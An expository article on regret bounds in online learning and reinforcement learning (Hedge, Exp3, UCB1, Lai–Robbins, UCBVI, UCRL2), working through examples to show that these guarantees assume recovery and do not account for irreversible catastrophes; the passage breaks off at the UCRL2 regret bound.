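# Regret bounds in online learning and why they ignore irreversible outcomes

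## What regret is and how to calculate it

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that learn in rounds and are scored on every choice, including those they make before they know anything. For example, a program that picks advertisements for a website has no separate practice period, and each bad choice loses a click. The usual measure of how well such algorithms perform is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed course of action over the same period. A regret bound is a theorem that gives an upper limit on this difference.

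Researchers have proved regret bounds for many settings, and most of the proofs assume that the learner can recover from any error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) observes that nearly all of learning theory makes this assumption, explicitly or implicitly. Whether a given bound rules out an irreversible mistake depends on what the regret calculation includes.

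### The protocol and the formula

An online learning problem runs for a number of rounds known as the horizon, written $T$. Every round has the same shape. The learner picks one action from a fixed list. The environment attaches a loss to each action on the list, usually a number between 0 and 1. The learner pays the loss of the action it picked and receives some information about the losses. After round $T$ one adds up two totals and subtracts:

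$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a)$$

Here $a_t$ is the learner's action in round $t$, and $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss of action $a$ in that round. The first sum is the learner's total loss. The second term is the total loss the learner would have had by playing the single best action in every round. This action is called the comparator, and one can identify it only in hindsight. Five rounds with two actions, A and B, are enough to illustrate the formula.

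| Round | Loss of A | Loss of B | Learner plays | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | A | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | A | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 4 | | 3 |

A is the better fixed action, with a total loss of 2. The learner's total loss is 3, so its regret is 1, or 0.2 per round. All of that regret comes from round 1. The learner made an equally bad choice in round 2, when B had zero loss, but this adds no regret because the comparator also played A and had the same loss. Round 4 adds no regret either, because both actions had the same loss.

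Regret depends heavily on the comparator. The learner's regret against B is −1, because it lost 1 less than B would have. Its regret is 2 against a clairvoyant comparator that picks the action with the lower loss every round and loses only 1 in total. Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019) covers such changing comparators in a late chapter and uses a single fixed one for most of the book, which is the common practice.

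The definition of regret varies between papers in two ways. Papers that use rewards instead of losses reverse the subtraction, so regret is the comparator's total reward minus the learner's. Some papers also divide by the horizon. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) does this, so its regret is an average per round, whereas Orabona's is a total.

### Why the yardstick is relative

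Regret measures a learner against a comparator instead of a fixed target because no learner can guarantee meeting a target when losses are arbitrary. For example, if every action has a loss of 1 in every round, every learner has a total loss of $T$ after $T$ rounds. Its regret is zero, which seems fair because it had no better option.

Orabona reaches the same definition from a guessing game. In each round, a player guesses a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared distance to the true number. If the true numbers come from one fixed probability distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, a player who knew the distribution could do no better than guess its mean each time, for an expected total loss of $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. The natural score for a player who does not know the distribution is the excess over $\sigma^2 T$. The quantity $\sigma^2 T$ is also the expected total loss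 of the best single guess, repeated in every round. Without a fixed distribution, $\sigma^2$ is undefined, but there is still a best single guess for the numbers that actually occurred. Regret is the player's total loss minus the total loss of that guess.

Regret measures a learner's performance relative to a comparator, so low regret guarantees good performance only if the comparator performs well. If every fixed action does terribly, a learner with zero regret may do terribly too.

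Hartline gives a short proof that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee low regret when it must choose from a finite list of actions with arbitrary payoffs. Whoever sets the losses can work out the algorithm's next choice in advance, assign it a loss of 1, and assign every other action a loss of 0. The learner then loses $T$ over $T$ rounds. But if there are two or more actions, the learner must have played at least one of them in no more than half of the rounds, and always playing that action would have lost at most $T/2$. The regret is therefore at least $T/2$ for every $T$. This is why algorithms for arbitrary losses choose at random, with probabilities that they adjust as they go.

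### Origins in statistics and game theory

The idea of scoring a learner by how much it loses through ignorance goes back to mathematical statistics. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, Robbins (1952) asked how a person should choose which of two coins of unknown bias to toss each time if every head pays a dollar. He measured the average shortfall per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Picking a coin at random and keeping it can lose an average of 50 cents a toss, while switching coins only after tails loses at most about 17 cents a toss in the long run.

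Robbins then described a rule whose shortfall per toss goes to zero for any pair of coins. The player tosses the coin with the better record so far, except on certain tosses set aside in advance for each coin regardless of its record. These reserved tosses become rarer but never stop, so the player keeps trying the coin that looks worse. This does little harm when the worst that can happen is a missed dollar.

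Robbins's coins had fixed biases, but James Hannan, who had begun his doctoral research under Robbins, removed the chance mechanism in a 1957 paper on games that two players repeat many times. He showed that, whatever the opponent does, a player who randomises suitably can bring the average loss down to that of the best fixed action against the opponent's actual moves. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010) report that few people knew the details of these results before computer scientists rediscovered them in the 1990s, and suggest that Hannan's cryptic style and notation may be why. Orabona traces the concept of regret to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 and tentatively credits John Milnor with the name in the same year. Savage disliked the term as "charged with emotion".

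### What the learner sees and where the losses come from

Regret bounds depend on what the learner observes after each round. Under full feedback, the learner sees the loss of every action, including those it did not take, while under bandit feedback it sees only the loss of the action it took. The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", an American name for a slot machine, because a gambler choosing among slot machines learns only what the chosen machine pays. Actions in a bandit problem are therefore called arms.

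In the five-round table, a learner with bandit feedback would see only the losses 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. It could not calculate its own regret, because it would not see A's loss in rounds 1 and 4 or B's loss in rounds 2, 3 and 5. Depending on those missing entries, its regret could be anywhere from 0 to 2.

This difference matters a good deal when actions can be dangerous. With full feedback, the learner sees the loss from a harmful action without taking it, whereas with bandit feedback it has to take the action to find out. Some cases fall in between. In his foreword to Orabona's book, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter whose users comment only on the messages that reach their inbox.

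Bounds also differ in what they assume about the source of the losses. In the stochastic (random) setting, each action has its own unknown probability distribution, and its losses are independent draws from that distribution. The adversarial setting makes no such assumption, so a bound must hold for any sequence of losses. The "adversary" is the mechanism that sets the losses, and it need not be hostile. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines an oblivious adversary as one that fixes the losses of all actions for all rounds in advance.

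As Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, the comparison is hard to interpret when the adversary is adaptive, meaning that it can respond to the learner's earlier choices. If the learner had played A in all five rounds, such an adversary might have assigned A quite different losses from those in the table. Ordinary regret still uses the table, while a variant called policy regret uses the losses that would have occurred if the learner had made the comparator's choices.

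### Expected regret and bounds with high probability

When the losses or the learner's choices are random, regret is random too, so a bound has to apply to a particular feature of it. Many bounds apply to expected regret, the average over all possible runs. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi distinguish this from the weaker pseudo-regret, which compares the learner with the action that has the best expected total instead of the action that did best in the actual run.

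Expected regret and pseudo-regret can differ even in a single round. If two actions each cost 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, then any learner has an expected cost of 1/2. So does each action, so the pseudo-regret is 0. But the better action in hindsight costs 1 only if both do, which has probability 1/4. The expected regret is therefore 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, even though no learner could have had a lower expected cost. Researchers often bound the pseudo-regret in stochastic problems because it doesn't count the comparator's luck against the learner.

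Expected regret can be low even if regret is occasionally very high. A learner with regret 0 in 99 runs out of 100 and regret 1,000 in the remaining one has an expected regret of 10, the same as a learner whose regret is 10 every time. A high-probability bound instead states that regret stays below some level with probability at least $1-\rho$. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (2017) defines low-regret algorithms in both ways.

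The high-probability form is usually more informative about bad luck, but this depends on $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.01$, the first of those two learners satisfies a bound of zero, because the run with regret 1,000 falls within the 1% of cases that the bound excludes.

### Why "no-regret" describes an average

Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than the horizon $T$, so that $R_T/T$ goes to zero as $T$ increases. An algorithm with this property is called no-regret. Orabona requires only that the limit of $R_T/T$ be at most zero for every fixed comparator, since regret can be negative when the learner beats the comparator.

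The term "no-regret" can be misleading, because a no-regret algorithm's total regret can grow without limit while its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose an algorithm's regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$, a common growth rate. After 100 rounds its regret is 10, or 0.1 per round. After 10,000 rounds it is 100, or 0.01 per round, and after a million it is 1,000, or 0.001 per round. Someone who has to live with the consequences of each mistake will care about the total.

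The definition also doesn't specify how regret is spread across rounds. A total of 100 over 10,000 rounds could come from losing 0.01 in every round, or from making the worst available choice in 100 rounds. Plaut and colleagues set a much stricter standard for the part of their work that concerns catastrophe. They require subconstant regret, which means that total regret, not only the average, goes to zero as the horizon grows.

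### States, policies and traps

In the table above, the learner's choice of B in round 1 did not affect A's loss in round 2. Hartline calls this classical model stateless because an action affects only the payoff of its own round. Describing lasting consequences requires a model in which actions change the situation.

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) list its components in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*: a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state and action, a reward and the probabilities of the next state. They also include a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight, but over a fixed horizon one can leave it out and add up the rewards. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

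A machine with three states, Running, Stalled and Broken, makes a small example. For simplicity each action here has only one possible outcome.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | steady | 1 | Running |
| Running | rush | 1 | Stalled |
| Stalled | restart | 0 | Running |
| Stalled | force | 0 | Broken |
| Broken | any | 0 | Broken |

What a learner needs in an MDP is a policy, that is, a rule that assigns an action (or a probability for each action) to every state. Regret extends to policies in the obvious way. The comparator is now the best policy instead of the best action, and regret is its expected total reward minus the learner's:

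$$R_T = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over the policies, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at round $t$. Both runs begin in the same state and then follow their own paths. Plaut and colleagues use a slightly more general version that compares the learner with a mentor, an outside party who shows the learner what to do when asked and who need not be optimal.

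If the start state is Running, the best policy plays "steady" in every round and earns $T$. Suppose a learner plays "steady" twice, then "rush", then "restart", and "steady" from then on. It misses one unit of reward, in round 4, so its regret is 1 whether the horizon is 10 rounds or 10,000. A second learner makes the same first three moves but plays "force" in round 4. It has earned 3 by then and never earns anything again, so its regret is $T-3$, which is 7 after ten rounds and 997 after a thousand. Its average regret approaches 1 as $T$ grows, the highest value possible here.

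These two learners differ in a single choice, and the reward in that round was 0 either way, so a learner could not tell from the immediate reward that "force" was the worse action. It was worse only because of the state it led to.

Broken is a trap, meaning a state or group of states from which the learner can never regain the best attainable long-run reward. Stalled also gives no reward, but it is not a trap because "restart" leads back to Running. Broken would still be a trap if it gave 0.9 per round forever, and the learner would lose 0.1 in every remaining round. Two kinds of breakdown that lead only to each other would together form a trap.

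A catastrophe is an error that no later behaviour can make up for. In the example, the catastrophe is choosing "force" when the machine has stalled. Plaut and colleagues use the word informally in this sense, and give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

The first learner "makes good" its mistake only in the sense that it returns to a reward of one unit per round. It never recovers the unit it missed, because no round gives a reward above 1, but the effect of that unit on the average reward shrinks toward zero over a long horizon. After a catastrophe, the reward per round stays lower permanently.

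A bandit problem with random losses is an MDP with only one state. Whatever the learner does, the next round offers the same arms with the same loss distributions, so the problem cannot contain a trap.

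## Reading the guarantees for prediction and bandit problems

Hedge, Exp3 and UCB1 are standard algorithms for problems without states. They differ in what the learner sees and how the losses are generated, and each has a regret bound that a reader can calculate by hand.

### Hedge and the total weight

Hedge is for problems with full feedback. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) obtained it by adapting an earlier weight-update rule of Littlestone and Warmuth. The learner keeps a weight $w_t(a)$, initially 1, for each of $N$ actions. Each round has three steps.

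1. The learner picks action $a$ with probability $p_t(a) = w_t(a)/W_t$, where $W_t$ is the sum of all the weights.
2. It sees the losses, which lie between 0 and 1.
3. It multiplies the weight of each action by $e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}$.

The number $\eta$ is the learning rate. A loss of 0 leaves an action's weight unchanged, and a loss of 1 multiplies it by $e^{-\eta}$.

The proof of the regret bound follows the total weight $W_t$ and limits it from both sides. After $T$ rounds, an action with total loss $L$ has weight $e^{-\eta L}$. The total weight is at least the weight of the best action, whose total loss is $L^*$:

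$$W_{T+1} \ge e^{-\eta L^*}$$

For the other side, one round multiplies the total weight by $\sum_a p_t(a)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(a)}$, which is the average of $e^{-\eta \ell}$ over the learner's random choice. Hoeffding's lemma, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state for variables between 0 and 1, implies that this average is at most $e^{-\eta m_t + \eta^2/8}$, where $m_t$ is the learner's expected loss in that round. Since the total weight starts at $N$, multiplying these factors over all rounds gives

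$$W_{T+1} \le N e^{-\eta M + \eta^2 T/8}$$

where $M$ is the learner's expected total loss. So a learner that loses a lot must have seen the total weight shrink a lot, but the total cannot shrink below the weight of the best action. Putting the two inequalities together, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ leaves a bound on the expected regret:

$$M - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

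A small $\eta$ makes the first term large because the learner reacts slowly, and a large $\eta$ makes the second term large. The sum is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, where it equals $\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$.

The five-round table with actions A and B can be used to check the bound. With $N=2$ and $T=5$, the learning rate is about 1.05 and the bound is 1.32. Hedge's expected losses in the five rounds are 0.5, 0.74, 0.5, 1 and 0.26, which add up to 3. Action A's total loss is 2, so the expected regret is 1, which is below the bound.

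With 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 107, or 0.011 per round. It holds for every sequence of losses between 0 and 1. The bound limits how much more Hedge loses than the best action, so if the best action loses 9,000, Hedge may lose 9,107. It applies to the average over the learner's random choices, and a single run can do worse.

The constant in the bound depends on the proof as well as on the algorithm. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$ for Hedge with half the learning rate, which gives 215 here instead of 107, and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise. The best learning rate also depends on $T$, so the learner has to know $T$ in advance. A learning rate that falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$ avoids this but makes the constant larger. According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*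 (2018), no algorithm's worst-case regret can grow more slowly than order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, although the bound is often loose on easier data.

Even with full feedback, Hedge can still take plainly bad actions. Suppose one of the 10 actions has a loss of 1 every round and the other nine have a loss of 0. The learner sees these losses after round 1, but the bad action's weight falls by only about 4% a round. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge plays it 2.5 times on average, and at least once in about 92% of runs. The expected regret is therefore 2.5, far below the guaranteed upper bound of 107.

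### Exp3 and the price of seeing one reward

Under bandit feedback, the learner cannot update the weights of the actions it did not take, because it does not observe their rewards. Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation", replaces the missing rewards with estimates. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) describes it for $K$ arms with rewards between 0 and 1.

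The estimate for the arm the learner played is its reward divided by the probability of playing it. The estimate for every other arm is zero. Suppose the learner plays an arm with probability 0.05, and the arm's reward in this round is 0.8. The estimate is 0.8/0.05 = 16 with probability 0.05, and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, the true reward. Dividing by the probability compensates for the zero estimates in rounds when the learner plays another arm.

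So the estimates are right on average, but each one is very noisy, and the noise is worst for arms that the learner seldom plays. Exp3 therefore spends a fraction $\gamma$ of its rounds on arms picked uniformly at random, and uses the weights in the rest:

$$p_t(i) = (1-\gamma)\frac{w_t(i)}{W_t} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Auer and colleagues explain that without the random rounds, the learner might stop playing an arm after a few low rewards and miss large rewards that the arm gives later. After each round, the learner multiplies each arm's weight by $e^{\gamma \hat{x}/K}$, where $\hat{x}$ is the arm's estimated reward.

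The proof again follows the total weight. In Hedge's proof, each round contributes an error term of $\eta^2/8$, however many actions there are. For Exp3 the matching term depends on the squares of the estimates, and its average can be as large as the sum of all $K$ arms' rewards in that round. This is how the number of arms enters the bound. With the best choice of $\gamma$, the expected regret is at most

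$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{TK\ln K}$$

For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds this is about 1,258, nearly 12 times Hedge's bound. Only part of that ratio comes from the learner seeing less. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse a version of Exp3 without the uniformly random rounds and prove a pseudo-regret bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$, or about 679. This is larger than Hedge's bound by a factor of $2\sqrt{K}$, or about 6.3.

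Upper bounds cannot show that bandit feedback necessarily increases regret, because a better algorithm or proof might remove the difference. Auer and colleagues therefore also prove a lower bound. For any number of arms $K$ and any horizon $T$, there is a random way of assigning rewards that gives every algorithm an expected regret of at least $\frac{1}{20}\min\{\sqrt{KT},\,T\}$. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound is only 16, which does not rule out a bandit algorithm as good as Hedge. With 2,000 arms over the same 10,000 rounds, it is 224, while Hedge's upper bound is 195, so no bandit algorithm can match Hedge's full-feedback guarantee at that size.

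The figure of 1,258 is an average over runs, which matters more than usual for Exp3 because its estimates are so noisy that the regret in a single run may be of order $T^{3/4}$, not $\sqrt{T}$. Auer and colleagues give a modified algorithm, Exp3.P, with a bound that holds with high probability. For a 99% guarantee with 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, their formula comes to about 7,700. Regret cannot exceed 10,000 in this problem, so someone who needs 99% confidence learns little from the theorem at this horizon.

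The random rounds also make Exp3 keep playing every arm, however badly that arm has done. With the best $\gamma$ here, about 0.037, Exp3 plays each arm at least 37 times on average.

### UCB1 and the confidence bonus

UCB1 is for the stochastic setting, with rewards between 0 and 1. It makes no random choices of its own. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, have the learner play every arm once and then, in each later round, play the arm with the highest value of

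$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s_i}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_i$ is the arm's average reward so far, $s_i$ is the number of times the learner has played it, and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The square root is the confidence bonus, which shrinks as the learner plays the arm more. The constant 2 makes the bonus large enough that the probability of a given average falling below the arm's true mean by more than the bonus is at most $t^{-4}$.

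Suppose that after 1,000 rounds, arm A has averaged 0.8 and arm B has averaged 0.5. If the learner has played A 900 times and B 100 times, the scores are 0.92 for A and 0.87 for B, so it plays A. If it has played A 930 times and B only 70 times, B's score rises to 0.94 and the learner plays B, even though B's average is much lower. Since $\ln t$ keeps growing, so does the bonus of any arm the learner ignores, and the learner eventually plays that arm again.

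The regret bound comes from counting plays. Write $\Delta_i$ for the gap between the best arm's mean and that of arm $i$. Every play of arm $i$ costs $\Delta_i$ on average, so the regret (strictly the pseudo-regret) is the sum over arms of $\Delta_i$ times the expected number of plays. UCB1 can prefer a worse arm to the best one only if the best arm's average is misleadingly low, or the worse arm's average is misleadingly high, or the worse arm's bonus is still more than half the gap. The bonus stops being that large once the learner has played the arm $8\ln T/\Delta_i^2$ times. Misleading averages are so rare that together they add only a small constant. The result is

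$$\sum_{i:\Delta_i>0} \frac{8\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_{i}\Delta_i$$

Small gaps make this bound large, because similar arms are hard to tell apart. With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.4, the bound is 186. With a gap of 0.01, it is about 7,400. That bound is still true, but it is useless because playing the worse arm in every round would give a regret of only 100.

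A logarithmic bound can be large, though people often read "logarithmic" as "small". The table below compares the bounds for 10 arms. The UCB1 bound assumes that nine of them are each 0.4 worse than the best.

| Algorithm | The learner sees | Source of losses or rewards | Bound, 10,000 rounds | Bound, 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | every action | arbitrary | 107 | 1,073 |
| Exp3 | the arm it played | arbitrary | 1,258 | 12,580 |
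| UCB1 | the arm it played | fixed distributions | 1,673 | 2,502 |

At 10,000 rounds, UCB1's bound is the largest of the three, even though UCB1 addresses an easier problem than Exp3 does. The bound's slow growth makes it smaller than the other two only over longer horizons.

UCB1's logarithmic regret and the lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ both concern random arms, but the Exp3 paper by Auer and colleagues explains that the two results fix the arms at different times. UCB1's regret grows like $\ln T$ when the arms stay the same as $T$ grows. For the lower bound, the arms are chosen after $T$, so the gaps between their mean rewards can be so small that $T$ rounds are barely enough to detect them. A reader who doesn't know the gaps in advance should rely on the $\sqrt{T}$ figure.

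A better bound also doesn't always mean a better algorithm. In the UCB1 paper, Auer and colleagues also tested a variant whose bonus accounts for how much each arm's rewards vary. It did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially all their experiments, but they could not prove a regret bound for it. UCB1 also occasionally performs very badly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that its chance of incurring regret proportional to $T$ falls only as a power of $T$, and that algorithms that don't use the horizon can do essentially no better.

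### Why a bandit guarantee requires trying bad arms

Exp3 and UCB1 both keep going back to arms that look bad, as Robbins's coin-tossing rule did. In 1985 Lai and Robbins proved that an algorithm can't do well on every problem if it tries a bad arm once or twice and then leaves it alone.

If a bandit problem has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, a learner that always plays the first arm has zero regret without exploring. But it would still play the first arm if the second paid 1 with probability 0.95, and would then lose an average of 0.05 per round, or 50,000 over a million rounds. A learner that tries the second arm once and drops it after a 0 would also have expected regret that grows in proportion to the horizon. The 0.95 arm pays 0 on its first play with probability 0.05, so the expected regret over a million rounds is about 2,500.

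Lai and Robbins therefore considered only algorithms that do reasonably well whatever the arms are. An algorithm is uniformly good if, for every set of arms, the expected number of plays of each worse arm grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$. UCB1 meets this condition. For arms that pay 0 or 1, as Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the theorem, the regret of any uniformly good algorithm satisfies

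$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{\bar{R}_T}{\ln T} \;\ge\; \sum_{i:\Delta_i>0}\frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the mean of arm $i$, $\mu^*$ is the best mean, and

$$\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*) = \mu_i\ln\frac{\mu_i}{\mu^*} + (1-\mu_i)\ln\frac{1-\mu_i}{1-\mu^*}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ measures how quickly data from an arm with mean $\mu_i$ rule out the possibility that its mean is $\mu^*$. The learner must play each worse arm about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_i,\mu^*)$ times.

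The proof compares the real problem with an altered one in which arm 2's mean is slightly above 0.9. Arm 2 is the best arm in the altered problem, so a uniformly good algorithm must play it nearly all the time there. Arm 1 is the same in both problems, so the learner can distinguish them only by playing arm 2. If it plays arm 2 too few times in the real problem, it will sometimes see the same rewards in the altered problem and play arm 2 too little there too.

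We can use likelihoods to calculate how many plays are too few. A reward of 1 from arm 2 is 1.8 times as likely if the mean is 0.9 as if it is 0.5, and a reward of 0 is 0.2 times as likely. When the true mean is 0.5, both rewards are equally common, so a typical pair of plays multiplies the odds in favour of the altered problem by 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 0.6 per play. After 27 plays the factor is $0.6^{27}$, about one in a million.

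With a horizon of a million rounds, the learner can stop at roughly this point. If it is wrong, it will play the wrong arm for nearly a million rounds, but the chance of that is one in a million, so the expected number of wrong plays is about one. If it stops after half as many plays of arm 2, the factor is about one in a thousand, and the expected number of wrong plays in the altered problem is around 1,000, which is $\sqrt{T}$. A uniformly good algorithm's expected number of wrong plays must grow more slowly than any positive power of $T$, so it has to keep playing arm 2.

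The formula gives the same answer. The divergence $\mathrm{kl}(0.5, 0.9)$ is about 0.511 and $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$ is about 13.8, so the learner must play the worse arm about 27 times, for a regret of about 10.8. Every tenfold increase in the horizon adds another 4.5 plays. UCB1's guarantee is much looser, allowing about 695 plays of the worse arm in this example.

The figure of 27 is not a strict minimum at a million rounds, because the theorem concerns the limit as $T$ grows. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, compared the limit with how algorithms behave on published data such as film ratings. The algorithms that are optimal in the limit stayed below the Lai–Robbins figure at every horizon he tested, so the formula overstates what practical horizons require. The example with the 0.95 arm does not depend on a limit, so the argument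 for exploring at all still holds.

The argument depends on the neglected arm possibly being the best. If arm 1 always gave a reward of 1, no arm could beat it, so the divergence would be infinite and the lower bound zero. The learner has to explore because it doesn't know how good the other arms are, and anything that rules out a better arm in advance reduces the need to explore.

### If one pull could be fatal

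Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi note that Thompson's original motivation for studying bandit problems in 1933 was clinical trials, where a doctor must decide which treatment to give the next patient. If a reward of 1 means that the patient survives, and the two treatments have survival rates of 0.9 and 0.5, then the regret of 10.8 means about eleven more deaths than if every patient had received the better treatment.

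The model still fits even though those deaths are irreversible, because the next patient has the same chance of survival as before. Regret counts each death as one unit, the same as a lost click in an advertising problem. Whether a near-optimal average justifies eleven deaths in a million is an ethical question outside the theorem's scope.

If every play of the worse arm also carries a 1% chance of destroying the system, so that no arm gives any reward afterwards, the chance of destruction over 27 plays is about 24%. If the worse arm is certain to destroy the system, UCB1 destroys it in its opening rounds, because it begins by playing every arm. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, Exp3 has a chance of less than one in $10^{15}$ of never playing a given arm.

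The regret formula doesn't account for the possibility that an arm destroys the system. It adds 0.4 for each play of the worse arm, which is the difference between the two arms' average rewards in that round. If the system is destroyed in round 1,000 of a million, the actual loss is the 0.9 per round that the better arm would have produced from then on, or about 899,000. Lowering the fatal arm's reward doesn't fix the calculation, because rewards can't go below 0, and widening their range to fit the damage increases the bound proportionally.

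The theorems' assumptions exclude irreversible outcomes, so such outcomes don't contradict them. UCB1's theorem and the Lai–Robbins bound apply to problems with a single state, where the better arm's average reward stays at 0.9 however many times the learner pulls the worse arm. The adversary in the Exp3 paper is oblivious, so the learner's actions can't change later rewards there either.

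## Checking whether a reinforcement learning guarantee assumes recovery

Reinforcement learning means learning to act in an MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are unknown. Its regret bounds cover problems with many states, so unlike the bandit bounds, they can apply to a machine that breaks. Most of them still limit the loss a breakdown can cause, either because the environment returns the learner to a starting state at fixed intervals or because the theorem assumes that the learner can get back from wherever it goes. This assumption is sometimes stated in the description of the problem or the definition of regret instead of in the theorem itself.

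### Episodes that end in a reset

In an episodic problem, the learner plays $K$ episodes of $H$ rounds each, which makes $T = KH$ rounds in total. Each episode begins in a fresh start state. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm for this setting called UCBVI, short for "upper confidence bound value iteration". They add up regret one episode at a time:

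$$\text{Regret}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ V^*(x_k) - V^{\pi_k}(x_k) \right]$$

Here $x_k$ is the start state of episode $k$, $V^*(x_k)$ is the best expected total reward over $H$ rounds from that state, and $V^{\pi_k}(x_k)$ is the expected total reward under the policy the learner used. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so each episode adds at most $H$ to the regret.

The learner that broke the machine with the states Running, Stalled and Broken in round 4 lost 997 over a single run of 1,000 rounds. If every episode instead lasts 10 rounds and starts in Running, the same mistake loses only 7, because the next episode begins with a working machine.

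The paper's Assumption 1 covers only the finite lists of states and actions and the range of the rewards. The reset is part of the problem description and appears in the formula only as the symbol $x_k$. The formula compares policies from whatever state the episode starts in. If nobody repaired the machine and the next episode started in Broken, the best policy would earn nothing from there either, so the episode would add no regret. Anyone applying the bound therefore has to check that each episode starts in a working state.

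UCBVI relies heavily on the resets because it explores optimistically. For every action in every state, it estimates the total reward that can follow, adds a confidence bonus as UCB1 does, and takes the action with the highest result. An untried action gets the value $H$, the maximum total reward for an episode. In the simpler of Azar and colleagues' two versions, the bonus after $N$ tries is $7HL/\sqrt{N}$, where $L = \ln(5SAT/\delta)$, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\delta$ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. For the machine, with a million rounds and $\delta = 0.01$, the value of "force" stays at its ceiling of 10 until the learner has tried it at least 23,000 times, breaking the machine each time.

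For long horizons, the sharper version's regret bound is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, or about 7,700 for this machine over a million rounds. The full theorem also has constants and a second term, $2500H^2S^2AL^2$, with a slightly larger $L$. That term alone is about 2.6 billion, but regret over a million rounds cannot exceed a million. The bound drops below the highest possible regret only after about 5.4 billion rounds, so it is not useful for a million rounds, even with a repair every 10 rounds.

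### UCRL2 and the diameter

Many systems have no reset. For these, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, study one unbroken run and define regret as

$$\Delta_T = T g^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$ and $g^*$ is the best long-run average reward per round. In place of resets they use a quantity called the diameter:

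$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \; \min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{rounds needed to get from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right]$$

The diameter of an MDP is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another, using the policy that is fastest on average for each pair of states. An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating.

Jaksch and colleagues write that a finite diameter $D$ "seems necessary for interesting bounds on the regret", because a learner that explores may end up in a bad part of the MDP and need up to $D$ rounds to get out. They offer this as a plausible reason but don't prove it. The next section proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

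Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in phases:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from its data so far.
2. It forms the set of plausible models, which are all the MDPs that lie within a margin of error around those estimates. The margins shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times the learner has tried the action in that state.
3. From this set it picks the model that allows the highest average reward, together with a policy that is almost the best for that model.
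4. It follows the policy until it has used some action in some state as often in this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then it returns to step 1.

If the true MDP is in the set, the chosen model's average reward is at least $g^*$, up to a small approximation error. When the policy earns that much, the learner has no regret. When it earns less, the resulting data narrow the margins and rule the model out. For an action the learner has never tried, the set includes a model in which that action leads straight to the best state, so UCRL2 favors "force" just as UCBVI does.

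With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any start state and any $T > 1$, its regret satisfies

$$\Delta_T \le 34 \, D S \sqrt{A T \ln(T/\delta)}$$

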